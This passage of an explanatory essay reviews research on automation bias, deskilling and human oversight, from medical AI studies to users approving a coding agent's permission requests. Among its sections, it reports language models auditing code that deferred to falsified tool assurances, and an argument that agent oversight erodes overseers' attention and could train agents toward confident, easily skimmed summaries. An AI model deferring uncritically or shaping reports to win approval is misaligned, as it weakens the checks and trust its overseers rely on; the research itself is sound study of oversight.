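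Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator followed bad instructions because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and believed the computer instead. But the scenario is not a fair test of the rival explanation, that people overrate computers, because the question told the students exactly how reliable the computer was. The simulator provides better support for her conclusion. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate, so a student who had seen the correct reading would have had no good reason to obey the computer. The students also relied too heavily on the computer despite underestimating its accuracy, which they put at only about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

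Each explanation may be right in different circumstances. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in earlier work that believing computers to be superior strongly predicted who would obey a wrong recommendation, in a task where all the contrary information was easy to see. The group held that attention and effort matter more when the information is harder to obtain. A caseworker who has to request a payslip from an employer may accept the system's recommendation to save effort. If she accepts it with the payslip already on her desk, excessive trust is a likelier reason.

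Trust can also cause inattention, since people have less reason to check a machine that they trust. Jovchevski and colleagues place Parasuraman and Manzey among those who explain automation bias by excessive trust, because the two wrote that overtrust induces both automation bias and complacency. How often people disregard contrary evidence they have seen remains in dispute.

Some people do not trust a system but follow its recommendations anyway, to protect themselves professionally. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk scores reliably predict behaviour but preferred to use them because a score reduced the professional risk of the decision. If a defendant reoffends after release, the judge can point to a low score, but she will have to explain herself if she ignored a high one. They also mention NarxCare, an American system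 that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who go against its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers, which can damage their reputation or lead to the loss of their licence.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Medicine has supplied much of the recent evidence, partly because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Automation bias* (2012), by Kate Goddard and colleagues, reviewed 74 studies and was published when most medical decision aids followed fixed rules. It proposed measuring automation bias by how often people drop a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, reports that the rates in that review ranged from 6 to 11 percent. It also cites a pooled estimate that a faulty aid raises the risk of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 percent. This is a relative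 increase, so a doctor who would have been wrong in 20 of 100 cases would be wrong in about 25.

Later experiments with images found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. They were wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

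| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images without one. Some of the images may have been difficult, but they would have to be extremely difficult to explain a fall in accuracy from about 80 percent to 20 percent. The experienced radiologists' better results also suggest that many of the wrong suggestions could be detected.

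Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate without help what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images belonged to a tumour. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the same people judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system made genuine mistakes because the researchers had trained it on one set of breast cancer images and then also applied it to others. It was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The screen also marked the cells the system had detected, which gave the pathologists some way to see where it had gone wrong.

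Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level required for one such test. The 28 participants made 560 estimates with the system's help. In 67 of these, they switched to the system's side of 25 percent, correcting a mistake of their own in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. As in the example of the caseworker, the rate would have been higher if they had divided only by the number of cases where the participant was right and the system wrong.

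The system improved the estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when a ten-second countdown put participants under time pressure. Bad switches were equally common with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were 27.8 points from the truth with it, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how strongly the system's figure pulled on the participants' own. If a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, the system gives 40 and she then settles on 30, she has moved halfway, and the advice has a weight of 0.5:

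weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A statistical model of all 560 estimates gave a weight of 0.44 to the system's figure and 0.55 to the pathologist's first estimate. The weight on the system's figure is not obviously excessive, because two equally accurate sources with independent errors should be weighted equally, for the same reason that averaging several caseworkers' judgments reduces noise. People usually move only about 30 percent of the way towards somebody else's advice, which is probably too little. It is more worrying that the pathologists also moved towards the system's poor estimates, though less far.

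The experiment lacked an important control group, one that did the task twice without the system. Pathologists' estimates are noisy, and someone who puts an image at 27 percent one day may put it at 23 percent two weeks later without any advice. If the second estimate and the system's were both on the wrong side of the cutoff, the switch would have counted as automation bias. Some of the 38 bad switches, and some of the 29 good ones, may therefore be ordinary noise.

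*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half the doctors could see the model's suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for accuracy and reasoning.

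The doctors offered sound suggestions averaged 84.9 percent, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half the patients came with a planted error, the loss on those patients was presumably about twice as large, or 28 points, unless the errors also affected the doctors' work on the others. NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors, reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the model, so the average includes doctors who may never have seen the bad advice.

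The researchers chose the errors, so it matters less that by late 2026 the best models were far more capable than GPT-4o. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but users might also trust it more. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier research in which users often failed to evaluate a system's output critically once they thought it highly reliable.

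Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental and quantitative studies, published between 2015 and 2025 with 19,774 participants in total, and found no single main cause of automation bias. Its strength varies with people's expertise and knowledge of AI, how their trust develops, how hard the output is to check and how complicated the system's explanations are. People who put more effort into checking are less likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Explanations can make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, and may increase misplaced trust among less experienced professionals.

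Experience has mixed effects. It clearly helped the radiologists in the mammography study, and the more experienced pathologists relied on the system slightly less. But according to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experienced pilots have probably seen many more flights on which the system gave no alert and nothing was wrong.

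Romeo and Conti's review is more useful for learning what worsens automation bias than for estimating how common it is. They searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so they were less likely to find studies in which people used a system sensibly. Many experiments also give participants wrong advice far more often than a working system would, because researchers could learn little from three errors in a thousand cases.

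### Whether the adviser has to be a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, responding to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, argue that any wrong information may have this effect, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A doctor whose senior colleague suggests the wrong diagnosis may also stop looking for the right one. If so, the term "automation bias" is misleading, because the weakness is a general one.

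The trial cannot settle this objection, because both of its groups received advice from the same model. A further group would have to receive the same wrong suggestions, word for word, but believe that they came from a human colleague. The source would not matter if that group did as badly as the doctors who had flawed advice from GPT-4o, but if it did better, those doctors would have been less critical because their advice came from a machine.

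A comparison group that received no advice would be just as useful. If doctors working alone would have scored 74 percent, the flawed suggestions did almost no harm compared with no advice, and most of the gap came from the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85 percent, the flawed suggestions account for almost all of the gap. The trial is consistent with either, so its 14-point gap measures the difference between good and bad advice, not the damage done by introducing the system.

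In another medical experiment, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, David Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated computer system, sometimes with automated warnings and sometimes without. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. The experiment did not test whether wrong advice from a pharmacist would have had the same effect.

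Jovchevski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) that varied the source of the advice, though in a game rather than a clinic. Participants had to decide whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's earlier choices. They first judged how likely the player was to cooperate in return, and some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI system or an expert. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent of those who received AI advice to cooperate. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

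This counts only partly against Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The participants may have thought that a computer could detect patterns in a record of choices, while an expert could only guess. A doctor may well defer more to an eminent specialist than to a chatbot. The experiment shows that the label "AI" can increase deference in at least one setting, but not that it does so everywhere.

Even if people are equally likely to accept wrong advice from a person and from a machine, a model's mistakes can reach doctors in every hospital that uses it. But if an organisation removes the model for this reason, its staff will go back to human advisers, who also mislead them. The organisation would have to compare how often the model and the human advisers are wrong, as well as how readily staff follow each.

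### Evidence overlooked and evidence set aside

The dispute over attention and trust also affects how much blame a person deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without checking contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, in which she knows the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. If a system refuses a claim because it has overestimated the claimant's earnings, and a payslip in the file proves the error, a caseworker who never opens the file shows weak bias. She shows strong bias if she reads the payslip, works out the right figure and still confirms the refusal because she assumes there must be a good reason for it.

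They regard weak bias as a form of negligence, because the person did not take the care her job required. One example is the students who prescribed drugs, who made errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. They see strong bias as a failure to exercise judgement, because the person has done the work and reached an answer, but then treats the machine's answer as more authoritative than her own. They cite the 38 bad switches in the pathology experiment as an example.

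Both definitions require contrary evidence that the person could realistically have used. Evidence in a database counts only if the person's role gave them the expertise and time to recognise that it conflicted with the recommendation. This excludes many cases that people loosely call automation bias, such as a caseworker accepting a wrong recommendation with only two minutes per file. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the condition to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets, where analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some approvals. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, they argue, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system rather than to automation bias, which places responsibility on whoever set the pace of approvals.

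The distinction is clear in theory but hard to observe. A computer can record whether a caseworker opened the payslip, but not whether she took it in. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors underweight the contrary information or look at it without really attending to it. If they look without attending, some apparent cases of strong bias would be more like weak ones.

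A sceptic might also doubt that strong bias exists, because the pathologists who switched may have been unsure of their first estimates, and it would then be rational to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the system is, whatever users think of their own abilities. They imagine a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular earnings will repay. The scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. They argue that he is biased because he ignores a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

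The example is convincing because the officer knows something specific about the data. Most users don't, and the pathologists had only the marked cells to go on. When such users switch to a wrong answer once, that is little evidence that they were wrong to defer. If a system is right in 70 percent of disagreements, a person who always defers will abandon a correct judgement in the other 30 percent but will still be right more often than if they never deferred.

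Deference should be judged by whether people would have done better to keep their first answers. In the pathology experiment, keeping the first answer would have been better in 38 cases and worse in 29, a difference small enough to be chance. Rosbach and colleagues also found that participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the system slightly less, as the sceptic would predict. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, participants moved only about 3 percentage points less of the way towards the system's figure. Uncertainty therefore seems to explain only a small part of the deference, although the researchers did not analyse the 38 bad switches separately.

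### Software that trusts software

An agency might hope to avoid these problems by having a language model check the system's output instead of a tired caseworker. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied a similar arrangement in computer security. They asked language models to audit code, some with a security flaw and some in which a programmer had repaired the flaw. They also gave the models notes from a program that analyses code, and falsified some of the notes. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, while a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. The models had the code and could have tested either claim against it.

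The models were much more likely to test the alarms than the assurances. In some models, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by as much as 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao confirmed the difference on seven further models from four companies. Accurate notes barely helped, so under these conditions the tool could reduce the models' accuracy considerably but improve it only a little.

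The language models in Liu and Gao's study deferred to a tool even though they do not get bored at the end of a shift or worry about who will take the blame, so deference does not require either. The models may have learned to defer from human writing, or from training that rewards agreement with whatever a user supplies. Telling them to be sceptical did not reliably help. However, the study used only short pieces of code in isolation, and automation bias in people may have different causes.

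This resembles what happened in the flight simulator when the aid was silent. An alarm leads the checker to the evidence that could refute it, but an assurance, like silence, gives the checker no reason to look. A model checking the benefits system might well check a note that a payslip is missing. A note that the claimant's earnings have already been verified is more dangerous, because the model may never compare the earnings with the payslip.

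## What long monitoring does to attention and skill

The students in Skitka's simulator flew for little more than an hour. People who supervise automated systems at work do it for months or years, and the system is right most of that time. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this experience makes them less fit for the job.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers mostly automate routine work, which leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people would do both badly.

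Monitoring an automated system is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep her attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, leaving the operator little time to act.

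Taking over from an automated system is hard because operators no longer get the practice it requires. Manual skill fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has only been watching has to work it out during the emergency. She will probably also need more than ordinary skill, since the designer could not automate a response to it.

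The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and the company could rely on their skill for years. In the benefits agency, a caseworker who once decided 500 claims a year knows what a seasonal worker's payslips look like, but a successor who has only ever confirmed what the screen displays may not. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

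She offered this as an argument, with little data of her own. Later researchers have tested her claim about attention more thoroughly than her claim about skill.

### When checking competes with other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

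After about 20 minutes, people whose routine stayed constant were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

This fits the explanation that Parasuraman later developed with Manzey, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It fits Bainbridge's account of boredom less well, since the people with nothing else to do performed best. But half an hour is a short shift, and other researchers have repeatedly found that attention to rare signals declines even when people have no other duties. People became less watchful when the automation's reliability was steady, perhaps because changes in reliability give them a reason to keep checking. The experiment does not show that high reliability is worse than low.

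The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling such people complacent. Someone who checks a dependable system once an hour will miss a failure that lasts ten minutes, even if hourly checks are right given her other work. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often a sensible person should have looked and show that the participant looked less often. Whether or not she is complacent, an organisation can't rely on her to catch such failures.

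### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated airport baggage screening task, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of them did.

Part of the reason is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. Most of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then used more realistic images of luggage, and many misses remained even when people could make corrections. The group also found the effect among radiologists, who missed about 30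 percent of the cancers that researchers had added to their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, but about 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where half the cases had cancer.

A person can also miss more rare errors because she is judging sensibly. Suppose that reading a file gives the caseworker an impression of how suspicious the system's recommendation looks. On her private scale, correct recommendations average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and both scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An impression of strength *x* is then *e*^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. If a share *p* of the recommendations are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by overruling the system only when

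*x* > 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]

With 10 percent of recommendations wrong, her threshold should be 2.1. With 1 percent wrong, it should be 3.3, which few of the wrong recommendations reach. Over 10,000 claims, this gives:

| System's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Share she catches | Wrong ones she confirms | Correct ones she overrules | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 46% | about 540 | about 160 | about 700 |
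| 1% | 100 | 10% | about 90 | about 5 | about 95 |

She reads the files equally well in both rows, but she catches nearly half of the poor system's errors and only a tenth of the good one's. So a checker can miss a larger share of errors when the system is more reliable, even if she never gets bored.

The claimants are still much better off with the good system. A big improvement in the system will normally outweigh a decline in the checking, but a small one may not. If the error rate falls from 10 to 8 percent while the share of errors the caseworker misses rises from 50 to 70 percent, the number of wrong recommendations she confirms rises from 500 to 560 in every 10,000. The more common danger is probably that the agency overestimates how many errors its staff will catch. After seeing them catch half of the old system's errors, it may assume they will catch half of the new one's.

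The example treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. As with the agency's lenient and strict settings, a caseworker whose job is to prevent wrongful refusals should use a lower threshold.

### A heart-sound system that stopped working

A system that has been reliable may also get worse without warning, perhaps because of a faulty update or a change in the patients it is used for. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a visual trace, and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of what they took to be an AI system's recommendations. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

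In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that they were right for 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the trace also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw each recommendation before they heard the sound. The others had to classify the sound first and could change their answer once they saw the recommendation. Classifying first was a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on advice, and the researchers expected it to help.

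Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent on the first ten sounds to 58 percent on the last ten. They did worse than the system would have done alone on the first ten, but on the other 30 they did better than the system and worse than people working without it. All of the system's recommendations for the last ten sounds were wrong, so 58 percent accuracy means that participants accepted about 42 percent of them.

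Judging first did not help. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52 percent right, barely better than chance, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the advice first. This difference is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm, because with 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the data for that block are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 27.

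The accuracy of the judge-first group's answers before they saw the advice did not decline significantly from block to block. Participants gave these answers after hearing the same recordings with the same mismatched traces, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall in the group's final accuracy. Participants often answered correctly at first and then changed to a wrong answer after seeing the advice.

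Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system, because their confidence fell significantly by the third block, while their trust in the system did not fall significantly until the fourth. The difference is slight, and by the end, confidence after seeing the advice and trust in the system had both fallen by just over a third of a point on a five-point scale.

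Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The early decline was hard to see. A doctor who is right 80 percent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the system's, would disagree with a 90 percent accurate system on about 26 percent of sounds and with a 60 percent accurate one on about 44 percent. Over ten sounds, her disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, which could easily be chance. But in the last block she would disagree about eight times in ten, and most participants still did not report a problem.

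A hospital could detect the early decline more easily. Across 1,000 sounds, the same doctor's disagreements would rise from about 260 to 440, an increase too large to mistake for chance. Schlicker and colleagues similarly say that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions at scale.

Doctors in a clinic might do better or worse than these participants. Eighteen of the 48 were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, which could have helped them spot a mistake. But they also had no queue of patients waiting, and a system in use would rarely fail as quickly or as completely as this one did.

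They also had not used the system for long. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on how reliance builds up. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. His article gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

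### Whether unaided skill declines

Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a system has taken over the practice, would be harder to reverse than inattention, which a person can correct, at least in principle. The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

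*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

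Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

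Doctors with decades of practice also seem more likely to have changed their habits than to have lost their skill in three months. In their reply to published letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors cite research in which AI assistance reduced visual engagement during colonoscopy. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a spot may keep waiting when it is off. One of the letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposes a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors search each frame less closely but give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The study offers no direct evidence of this shift in attention.

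In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors describe the work as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They also suggest that randomised trials could overstate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors worse at working without it, because the same doctors often do both in a trial. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28 percent of patients. Once they start using it, they find them in 30 percent with AI and 22 percent without. A trial would report a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection had risen by only 2 points from its level before AI was introduced.

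Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
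| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The experienced doctors did no better with it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors did better with it, but they were still learning. About 17 months passed between their average first-phase and third-phase examinations, and ordinary practice in between could have concealed some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

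The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade some time after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that abandons the software, but would be less reassuring for one that keeps it and has to work without it during a breakdown. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived, though there, too, experience may have hidden a loss.

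Bainbridge's worry about the next generation has barely been tested. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, a system that points out what beginners overlook may help them learn.

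### Approving what an agent does

Supervising an AI agent takes both attention and skill. A coding agent may ask its user for permission to delete a file, run a command or contact another computer. The user is responsible for stopping the agent from doing damage while she tries to get her own work done, much like the people in the 1993 experiment who had to steer while they monitored.

Suppose the agent sends its user 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If she spends two minutes on each, reviewing them will take more than six and a half hours a day, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. At five seconds each, she will need about 17 minutes. She will see about one dangerous request in a five-day week, so dangerous requests will be at least as rare as targets in the hardest visual-search experiments.

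Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. As with the Durham police, this proves little about attention, since a user who stops only the one dangerous request in 1,000 will approve 99.9 percent, almost the same as the 100 percent approved by a user who reads nothing. The refusals show that some users do more than click "yes", but they may have disliked the agent's approach rather than spotted a danger.

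Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They describe a user who has to follow the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions faster than she can read about them. She starts to approve requests without much thought, and as the agent does more of the work, she loses the knowledge she needs to judge it. If the developer then trains the agent to treat approvals as signs of success, a tired user's approval counts as much as a careful user's, and training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

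Mitchell and colleagues have fairly good evidence that people take shortcuts when they oversee an agent. They cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and had become distant from the code they were supposed to review. This research does not show that people's ability declines over time. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely on Bainbridge, studies of other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But essay writers are not supervising an agent, and people may be poor judges of their own decline. A stronger test would follow the same overseers for months and measure how many planted errors they caught. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility,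 not an observation.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their faults. The second reply depends on how agents change. If agents become much more reliable, there will be fewer errors to catch, and by the arithmetic of the benefits agency their users may be safer even though they check badly. But that arithmetic treated all errors as equally serious, and one deletion of a company's customer records can outweigh a thousand small improvements.

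*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. It recommends that people decide at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and that developers relax the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A user who gets five requests a day instead of 200 can spend far more time on each. But she will also have seen much less of the agent's work, so she may need that time just to find out what it has been doing.

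## When people overrule the system, and whether it helps

A reviewer can add mistakes as well as remove them, because some of the answers she overrules will have been right. Suppose the benefits agency's system gets a share *p* of its claims wrong. A caseworker corrects a share *c* of those mistakes, but she also wrongly changes a share *f* of the system's correct decisions. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

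*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all claims that she puts right, and the right side is the share that she spoils. If she corrects 30 percent of the mistakes and spoils 2 percent of the correct decisions, then over 10,000 claims the result depends on how good the system was to begin with:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
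|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 160 | 1,560 |

She improves the poor system and makes the good one worse, although she is equally skilled in both rows. Her review has no net effect when the system is wrong on one claim in 16, or 6.25 percent. If the supplier reduces the error rate below that, her review makes the results worse, even though she works as before.

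The agency may not know any of these three shares. But if the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so review helps whenever more than half of the overrides are right. Her overrides were right 44 percent of the time with the good system (150 of 340) and 79 percent of the time with the poor one (600 of 760). The agency could find out whether review helps by having a specialist re-examine a sample of overrides, without looking for the mistakes that nobody noticed.

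### Unequal costs and the right amount of suspicion

A wrongful refusal may do more harm than a wrongful grant, and this changes which decisions are worth reviewing. Suppose the system with the 5 percent error rate refuses 2,000 claims and grants 8,000, and the error rate is the same for both.

| What the caseworker reviews | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 refusals | 30 wrongful refusals | 38 wrongful grants |
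| 8,000 grants | 120 wrongful grants | 152 wrongful refusals |

If wrongful refusals and wrongful grants count equally, both reviews do more harm than good. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, reviewing the refusals prevents 90 units of harm and causes 38, while reviewing the grants prevents 120 and causes 456. In that case, the agency should ask the reviewer to check only the refusals.

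A person overseeing an automated system can change how readily she overrules it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for cues that a system has gone wrong. She may miss an error because the cue is not available in time or because she does not notice it. She also has to decide how strong a cue should be before she acts. If she lowers that threshold, she will catch more mistakes but overrule more correct decisions.

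If her impressions of correct and incorrect decisions follow overlapping bell curves, as in the earlier example of the caseworker's private scale, the same skill could produce any of these results with the 5 percent system:

| Her attitude | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 60% | 10% | about 1,150 |
| As before | 30% | 2% | 540 |
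| Cautious | 12% | 0.4% | about 475 |

The last row shows the best she can do if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Under the earlier threshold rule, she then overrules a decision only if her evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. If leaving a mistake in place is three times as bad as creating one, the required ratio is only a third as high. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the same logic to a person who works with an alarm. That person's best threshold depends on the payoffs, and she should be more willing to believe there is a problem when a reliable alarm has sounded than when it hasn't.

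A reviewer who knew how reliable the system was and set her threshold accordingly would therefore not increase the number of errors. But in this example she would remove only about 25 errors in 10,000 claims, which might not justify her salary.

### How people react to a machine's mistakes

Real reviewers may set the threshold too low because they distrust algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They apparently lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made larger mistakes.

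*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports in its review of the research that people will knowingly sacrifice accuracy for some control over a forecast. It also points out that researchers have studied algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of the future, such as sales or rearrests, and automation bias mostly in diagnosis. Any forecaster will be wrong fairly often, so people who use forecasts see the system fail regularly, while a pilot may fly for years without seeing a false engine warning.

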